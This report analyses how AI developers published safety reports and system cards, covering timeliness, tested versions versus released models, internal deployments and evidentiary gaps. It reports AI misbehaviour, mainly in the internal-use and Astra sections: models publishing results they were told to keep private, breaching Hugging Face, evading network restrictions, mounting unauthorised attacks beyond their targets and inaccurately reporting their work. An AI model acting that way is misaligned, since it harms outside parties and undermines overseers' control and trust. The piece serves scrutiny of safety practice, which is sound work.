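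A week later there was still no report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety testing. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would appear.

Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other leading developers. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but wrote that they at least did some assessment before release and documented it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling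 of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that, without a system card, it was hard to know what safety training Grok 4 had received.

Both men worked for competitors, and Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment for that reason. Still, anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had published no report, though outsiders could not check Marks's further claim that xAI had made no assessment at all.

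Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that claim. He wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results and did not address the complaint about publication. If he was right, xAI had a stronger defence under the Seoul commitments than its critics allowed, because it had promised to assess risks before deployment but had not explicitly promised a report on each model.

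Marks pointed to examples, found by users, in which Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including one about Israel and Palestine. xAI confirmed the behaviour and explained that when someone asked for the model's own view, Grok 4 reasoned that it had none and looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new wording.

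### What xAI published afterwards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August, 42 days after the release. An earlier edition may have existed, so 42 days is the upper limit.

The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI had tests for dangerous capabilities. For these tests, xAI removed the model's safeguards and compared some scores with those of human experts. On questions about practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer service and 71% in the consumer product, against 22% for experts. On a test of finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, it scored 47% and 44%, against 38% for experts. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and wrote that it had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

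This was the information Marks had asked for, and it makes the delay look worse because, by xAI's own account, Grok 4 was capable enough in biology to need extra protection. xAI did not date the tests or the filters, so it is unclear whether it had run the tests or added the filters by 9 July. The results it reported were also for the versions "now available" to customers in August, after it had changed the model's instructions at least once. The card includes a test for political bias but does not mention Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

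xAI was more punctual with its next few models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, in the week the company released that coding model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carry the dates of the models' launches. A prompt report did not guarantee that xAI had followed its own rules: Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated a safety policy xAI had published that same month.

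xAI was late again in 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, states that the model was already available in the company's consumer apps. xAI also reported that attackers could hijack the model in 33% of simulated cases by hiding instructions in material it read while using tools such as email, compared with 2% for Grok 4 on the same tests. On another test, Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of malicious multi-step tasks, up from 14%.

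xAI may have changed how it ran these tests, so the model itself may not have become that much worse. Readers could easily miss the difference, because the card compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 on most other measures but not on these two. Anyone who gave the new model access to their tools before April had no warning of either result.

Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI later that month, about three weeks after his own company had published the Grok 4.20 card. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", he replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

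By the summer xAI was trading as SpaceXAI, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought it. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July without a model card, which Park (2026) pointed out in the headline of *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. It published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days later. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities, and the first half is mostly about coding, office work and research. In the safety part, which customers did not have for the first six days, SpaceXAI reported that without its usual safeguards Grok 4.5 scored 80% on a test of attacking known software vulnerabilities, ahead of the 74% it gave for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

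The card's timing may have had more to do with the EU release than with the critics. Quartz (2026) reported at the launch that users in the European Union would have to wait until about mid-July, which is when the card appeared. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 12 August as the date the next model, Grok 4.6, entered the EU market, and that model's card has the same date. The late card for Grok 4 also refers to versions available "in the EU". SpaceXAI has not confirmed a connection, and two or three matching dates could be a coincidence.

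SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on time, but issued a revised edition on 17 August with corrected results for four tests, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. The revised edition lists the affected tests but not the old figures, so readers without the original cannot tell how large the errors were.

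## Do the reports describe the models that are actually in use?

Many safety reports describe a slightly different version of the model that people are using. Developers test several checkpoints, change models after launch and offer modes that perform differently, so a report can be accurate about a version its readers do not have. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent case, in December 2024. A February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the same problem. Reports are even less likely to cover models that a company uses only internally, because no public release prompts a report on them.

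### How a report can be accurate about the wrong model

One cause is that dangerous-capability evaluations can take weeks, and developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release. Some results therefore come from an older checkpoint than the one users get. Later training usually makes a model more capable, so low scores from an early checkpoint may understate what the released model can do.

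A report can also go out of date after publication, because developers improve models without changing their names. Unless they revise the report, it still describes the launch version. Google did revise its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it updated the model in May 2025.

Some models have a mode that uses more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or working on several answers at once. The underlying model may be the same, but the mode can solve problems that the standard version can't. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on the "pro" mode because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold in biology.

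Safeguards can also differ between testing and release. A helpful-only variant looks more dangerous than the released model, so testing one errs on the side of caution. It is worse to test a model behind strong filters and then release it with weaker ones, or let staff use it with none.

Developers can't avoid all of these mismatches, since repeating every test on the final version would delay each release. But they can state which version they used for each test and why the results still apply. OpenAI did not do this clearly for o1.

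### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI (2024) published the o1 system card on 5 December 2024, the day it released the model. The card reports that o1 did worse on some tests than o1-preview, the trial version from September. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, o1 solved 13% of the university-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones, while o1-preview solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

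The analyst Dylan Patel asked on social media what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1". He said the tests under the Preparedness Framework had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He wrote that he was not entirely sure why the company had not communicated this better.

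In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the exchange and argued that OpenAI had not published a proper system card for o1. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card covered the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

OpenAI had hinted at a difference once in the original card, by describing the tested model as "near-final" in the chapter on dangerous capabilities. It did not explain there how that model differed from the released one.

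On 19 December, OpenAI added a section on the scope of its testing to the card. In that edition, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints and identified which one each group of tests covered.

| Tests | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias | The version released on 5 December |
| Performance in other languages | The version released on 5 December |
| Dangerous capabilities | A near-final checkpoint |
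| External red-teaming | A near-final checkpoint |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning for deception | The 5 December version, according to the new section; o1-preview, according to the description of the test |

Mowshowitz was therefore right about the dangerous-capability tests, which matter most for the decision to release a model, but wrong that the refusal results came from a different version. He also guessed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had written in the original card that METR had an earlier checkpoint.

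The last row of the table shows an inconsistency that OpenAI did not correct. OpenAI reported that a monitoring program had flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, but wrote in the same passage that the responses came from o1-preview. If they did, the card's main figure on deception describes the older model.

### Did the difference matter?

OpenAI argued that the results for the near-final checkpoint still applied to the released model, because the base model had not changed and later training had brought only "incremental" improvements in following instructions and formats. This argument is weak for the hacking tests, because OpenAI had blamed o1's low scores on poor instruction-following, which the later training improved.

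The external evaluators' results suggest that such faults can hide a lot of capability. When METR gave the o1 checkpoint it was testing a simple set of tools and prompts, the model seemed to do worse than an already released model. With slightly adapted tools and prompts, it did better than the best public model did with the simple set. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly.

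US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, had similar trouble with an early version of o1, which made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The institutes adjusted their software to work around the mistakes. The American institute then measured a success rate of 45% for o1 on 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, compared with 35% for the best older model in its comparison. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

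Roon's defence was that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to showcase its abilities. But a weaker checkpoint is a poor choice for that purpose, because a low score is reassuring only if the tested model is at least as capable as the one people will use.

The effect on o1's release was probably small. OpenAI rated the model Low for cybersecurity and Medium overall, and its framework at the time allowed the company to release models rated Medium or below. A higher cybersecurity rating would have changed the decision only if it had been High. Mowshowitz suspected that o1 deserved Medium in more areas but would have been surprised by a High. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future model Medium when it should be High.

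The corrected card was already out of date when OpenAI added the new section, because the company had launched an improved o1 on 17 December. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the card did not cover this version or any future update. The new section also does not mention o1 pro, the mode Mowshowitz had asked about, which uses more computation.

OpenAI was clearer about o3-mini, which it released on 31 January 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* names both checkpoints from the start. OpenAI ran the red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on the near-final checkpoint, and everything else on the launched model.

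### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, the extended reasoning mode of its Gemini models. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports these scores in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

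The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, which showed the model was "safe to launch". Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, with its own model card.

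| Date | Product | ARC-AGI-2 score | Dangerous-capability results available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | Results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| 12 February 2026 | Updated Deep Think | 84.6% | Google pointed to the results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | New results, mostly for Deep Think mode |

### Did the update require a new assessment?

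Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, commits Google to assessing a new frontier model's risks before first offering it to outsiders. It also commits Google to a further assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google explains that such a change may alter the model's risks or undermine its earlier reasons for accepting them. It can skip steps where a previous assessment "is still appropriate".

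The update very probably met the test for a further assessment. Its score on a major reasoning benchmark had more than doubled, and reasoning is one of the areas Google lists for detecting a material increase. Google also called the release "a major upgrade" in *The latest AI news we announced in February*.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% in its ordinary reasoning mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think. If the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained and the extra computation for only 7.5. This weakens the objection Google could make that the comparison is unfair and the previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline, since any mode that uses more computation would be expected to beat the ordinary one.

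A better objection is that skill at abstract puzzles is not dangerous in itself. The spokesperson's first answer could mean that Google judged its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro to be still appropriate. But Google would then have needed a reason to think the weaker model's results held for the stronger one, and the replies Gallagher reports do not include one.

If the second answer is correct, whether Google kept its promise depends on how thorough the additional evaluations were. Google promised to assess the risk, and the passage containing that promise does not mention publication. If the evaluations amounted to a proper risk assessment, Google kept the promise, and the complaint is that users could not see the results. If they were a few quick checks, Google probably broke it. Google's brief statement does not make clear which it did.

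### Was it a new model?

Gallagher wrote that the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested the updated Deep Think was running on "an entirely new model", and that users "appear" to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Gallagher inferred this from the timing, and Google's first answer contradicts it.

Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is the best evidence that the model also powers Deep Think. It refers to the previous week's Deep Think update and calls Gemini 3.1 Pro "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* interprets this to mean that the new model powers Deep Think, while VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* interprets it to mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on lessons from the Deep Think series.

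Google's statements may be easier to reconcile than they look. According to Google DeepMind's new model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so a spokesperson could loosely have described an early version of 3.1 Pro as 3 Pro. The most likely explanation is that Deep Think was already running some version of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12 February, but calling that model "entirely new" overstates how much it differed from 3 Pro.

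Under the framework, a new frontier model needs an assessment before its first release, and an updated model needs one if its performance has materially increased. Google had to assess the model whether it was new or updated, unless it could show that an earlier assessment still applied.

### What the later card showed

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google reported a full evaluation under its framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google found that the model had not reached any capability threshold. The model passed the early-warning level for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but showed no more ability in Deep Think mode than in ordinary mode. The results for harmful manipulation were also unchanged.

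The newer model did better on other tests. On a set of AI research tasks scored against human solutions, it averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of awareness of its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently, including one about how often it was under oversight. The evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro therefore did not accurately describe the newer model, even though Google reached the same overall conclusion about both.

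The delay was short compared with the 34 days that Gemini 2.5 Pro's users waited for dangerous-capability results. Google did not date its tests in the card, but a full evaluation takes time, so some of the results may well have existed when the updated Deep Think came out. Google had also published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, so it had already accepted that Deep Think could merit its own report.

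The new card relies partly on documents about the old model. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, risks and mitigations, and the training data, and to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* for details of the dangerous-capability tests. This avoids repetition, but readers have to trust that the earlier information still applies to the new model.

Google replaced the framework in April 2026. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new framework clearer about how and when the company reassesses new versions of a model.

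### Models that only the company uses

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. If a company publishes a report only when it releases a model, the report comes too late for the risks of internal use, and unreleased models get no report.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published in July 2026, describes several of these risks. Staff, and anyone who breaks into the company, may have access to helpful-only variants without the usual safeguards. Internal models also help build their successors. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and a model in that position could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers in the wrong direction without doing anything conspicuous.

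People outside the company can also get hurt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

Outsiders may learn little about the models that developers use internally. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI publicised an internal model's achievements in mathematics. Two months later, on 20 July, it first disclosed that it had withdrawn the model over safety concerns, partly because the model had published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

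OpenAI deserves some credit. According to Transformer, no law required it to withdraw the model, and it logged the misbehaviour and kept the model out of use until it had better safeguards. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had since put the model back into internal use. None of these decisions involved a public release, so a company could have published every system card on time without reporting them.

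California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, but they can file those reports privately. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer.

### How long did disclosure take?

When no release prompts a report, the public depends on the developer to disclose what goes wrong. The table compares four incidents from 2026 by the time between the incident and the developer's own disclosure.

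| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days, if the first breach was in April |
| OpenAI | Internal model published private results | By 11 May | 20 July | At least 70 days |
| OpenAI | Agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
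| OpenAI | Agent evaded network restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Transformer estimated that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the May incident. The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report on it. The September dates come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

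A developer cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed, so not all of these delays reflect reluctance. OpenAI, for example, concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI's delays became shorter over the summer, but this is weak evidence of a change in policy. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach itself secret, and it was under much closer scrutiny afterwards. The table also omits incidents that developers have never disclosed, so the true delays may be longer.

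### Had OpenAI's internal model reached "Critical"?

The Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. Critics then argued that at least one of them had reached "Critical", the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

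According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

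Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the policy supported the same conclusion, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and used several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

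Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The policy refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. The requirement of "many" systems is another obstacle, since a single attack cannot show that a model could break into many well-defended targets.

The critics have a better case under the second route, which, as Nolan describes it, does not depend on the number of targets. They would still need to show that Hugging Face was well defended and that the strategy was new. The attack shows that the models were dangerous enough to make the question serious, but the facts public in July were not enough to answer it.

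OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Outsiders had no system card for the unreleased model, so they had to judge its capabilities from one attack. They would have had better evidence if OpenAI had published a short report with the model's cybersecurity scores and the company's rating when it began using the model internally.

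Johnson also questioned whether OpenAI had put in place the required safeguards on internal use. If a model is rated High and its developers use it heavily for research, OpenAI is supposed to have protections against the model deceiving them or working against them. In February, in a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that these protections were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The models in the July attack reportedly did so for days. By that standard, OpenAI should have had the protections in place for those models, if its internal use was extensive enough to require them.

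OpenAI disclosed more about its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, while it was still internal. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August, 27 days before the model's release began, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the company's first model at that level. This implies that OpenAI did not consider the unreleased model from July to have reached Critical, unless that model was an early version of Astra.

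## Do the reports contain enough evidence to check their conclusions?

Even the most detailed safety reports of 2025 contained too little evidence for an outsider to check their main conclusions. The reports of 2026 are longer and more open about bad results, but readers still have to trust the developer on several important points. Developers publish plenty of scores but explain much less about how they got them and why those scores mean a model is safe enough to release.

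A report's length is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, nearly eight times as many as OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. A longer report can cover more risks without giving better evidence for its conclusions.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader needs six things to check a test result: the task, the sample size, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, how well people do on the same task, the result that would have changed the developer's decision, and who verified the work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover most of these six things, though at most 23 apply to any one test because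 some are alternatives. The standard covers only the reporting, so a full account of a badly designed test could meet every applicable criterion.

A test's name rarely shows what the task is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that without a sample question, readers can't tell whether it tests factual recall or planning.

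An easier answer format can also hide a model's improvement. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's system card came out.

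Readers need the sample size to judge how much of a difference between two scores could be chance. They also need to know about elicitation, meaning the tools, instructions and number of attempts the testers gave the model.

Comparing a model with human experts can change how its scores are interpreted. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts took the harder version of the test.

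The most important thing for a developer to report is what result would have changed its decision. If it doesn't report this, almost any score is compatible with its conclusion.

Outside verification helps only if readers know who did it and what they could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

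### How the leading reports of 2025 compared

Reed and two colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose three of the most detailed reports of that spring, so other companies' reports would probably have scored worse. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that the scoring takes judgement. To limit the effect of their own judgement, two of them scored most of the tests separately, and the team invited each company to dispute the results before finalising them.

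The table shows their findings alongside page counts from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and compared seven companies' reports in 2025. The last column gives the highest count that Reed and colleagues mention for any single test.

| Report | Total pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Pages on outside tests | STREAM criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
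| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 | 11 of 23 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 of 19 |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | None listed | Not assessed |

Anthropic's report was almost four times as long as OpenAI's, but its best-documented test met no more of the criteria than OpenAI's did. Anthropic used much of the extra space to cover more tests and topics. It reported at least ten biological evaluations and spent 29 pages on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. That breadth is valuable, but it does not make any one result easier to check.

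The companies could fix some of the gaps by copying each other. For its virology score, Google gave error margins but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no error margins. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met any of the other seven. No report included a sample question or a full account of the elicitation, or named a concrete result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

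Meta's report on Llama 4 contained far less evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta wrote that experts had tested the model for help with weapons and that the company had assessed whether the model could automate cyberattacks, but it published no scores for either. The report did not cover AI research or deception. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek included no safety evaluations in its 22-page report on R1, and Zhipu included one page of them in its report on GLM-4.

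Anyone can download Llama 4 and test it, but only after Meta has made its files public. A developer can rarely undo that step, as McCaslin and colleagues note, so outside tests come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies report results that often look strong, then conclude that the model is safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

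Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, but it concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for that risk. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous. Anthropic gave numerical thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

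He found a similar gap in cybersecurity. For one set of simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three networks, so Opus 4 must have done well. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous cyber capabilities.

His second complaint was that companies elicit their models poorly, so that reported scores understate what the models can do.

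- Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks.
- Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar tasks rose from about 0.15 to more than 0.7 after Google recalculated it to allow several attempts.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

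Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of that gap may reflect different set-ups. Stein-Perlman also calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. He overstated OpenAI's results when he wrote that its models matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the o3 card, since most versions scored below the median expert on the laboratory-protocol test.

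His main argument still holds after these corrections because he does not claim that the models were dangerous. He accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta reached the right conclusion from tests that could not have supported it, and outsiders found the error because they could rerun the tests. For Llama 4, Meta published no scores that outsiders could compare with their own.

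He was also asking for something OpenAI had promised. McCaslin and colleagues quote the company's commitment to publish its capability evaluations and "our reasoning for the deployment decision".

### A worked example from the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one of the year's better-documented results. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges. OpenAI then built a test of whether its models would again go beyond their assigned target.

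One test used some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second "flag", the piece of text that proves a successful attack, in the testing software. The planted flags were easier to reach than the real ones, but nobody had asked the models to attack that software. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra made no substantial attacks on them and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

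| What a reader needs | What OpenAI's description gives | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The source of the problems, the planted targets and the behaviour expected | A sample problem and a definition of a "substantial" attack |
| Sample | Percentages for both models | The number of problems and attempts |
| Elicitation | Highest reasoning setting, no production safeguards, problems chosen for difficulty | The model's tools and time limits, and the checkpoint |
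| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol | A human comparison, though it would add little here |
| Result that would change the decision | A well-aligned model should leave the planted targets alone | The attack rate at which OpenAI would have delayed the release |
| Verification | OpenAI designed and ran the test | Any outside check of this result |

The missing sample size matters because the result is zero. If a model makes no attacks in *n* independent trials, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 6% for 50 trials and 0.75% for 400.

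A reader can estimate the number of attempts from another part of the card, where OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. One case rounds to 0.2% only if there were at least about 400 attempts, which suggests a respectable sample if both figures come from the same attempts. But OpenAI does not give the number of problems, and 400 attempts at five problems would be weaker evidence than 400 attempts at 100 problems.

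OpenAI is clearer about the test's limits. Six days after publication, it added that it had not trained Astra on planted flags but had penalised cheating in other tasks, so the test shows whether that training carries over to a new situation. It also warned that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

An outside test soon showed why that warning was needed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it depends on. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the rates were 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). UK AISI stressed that the attacks were simulated.

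The two findings differ on which model is more likely to overstep, but they don't contradict each other because they measure different kinds of overstepping. OpenAI's summary claim in the card that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore broader than any one test can support.

### What the longer cards of 2026 added

OpenAI's claims about cybersecurity have become easier to check since it rated Astra Critical, because it now claims that a model can do something. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found two previously unknown flaws during testing. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm whether such flaws are real.

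The next card, for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, includes similar evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical despite these failures.

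Once a developer concedes that a model has the top rating, the harder question is whether the model behaves well and the safeguards work. OpenAI has shifted much of its reporting to this question. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, about 50 of the first 70 pages cover alignment and how well OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning. Most of the claims in those pages are that something bad will not happen, which is harder to prove than that an attack works.

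OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is also better organised than the o3 card. It has separate sections for the tests that OpenAI used to assess each capability threshold and for "additional informational assessments". This partly addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers could not tell which tests determined a rating.

Both OpenAI cards have a change log. The log for GPT-6 Astra shows that on 9 September OpenAI removed a chart, to reduce confusion, and revised its account of how often the model reasons about being graded. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Readers can see from the log that the evidence has changed since the release, but the log, like SpaceXAI's revised card for Grok 4.6, omits the old scores.

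Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with openness about GPT-6.2. The company put several bad results in its opening summary. Both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and they more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging", but he did not expect the extra precautions to be enough when they mattered most.

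The failure to report obstacles shows why a published cut-off would help. In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not accurately tell users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than the shelved model, but a reader would need both models' scores and the cut-off OpenAI used to check.

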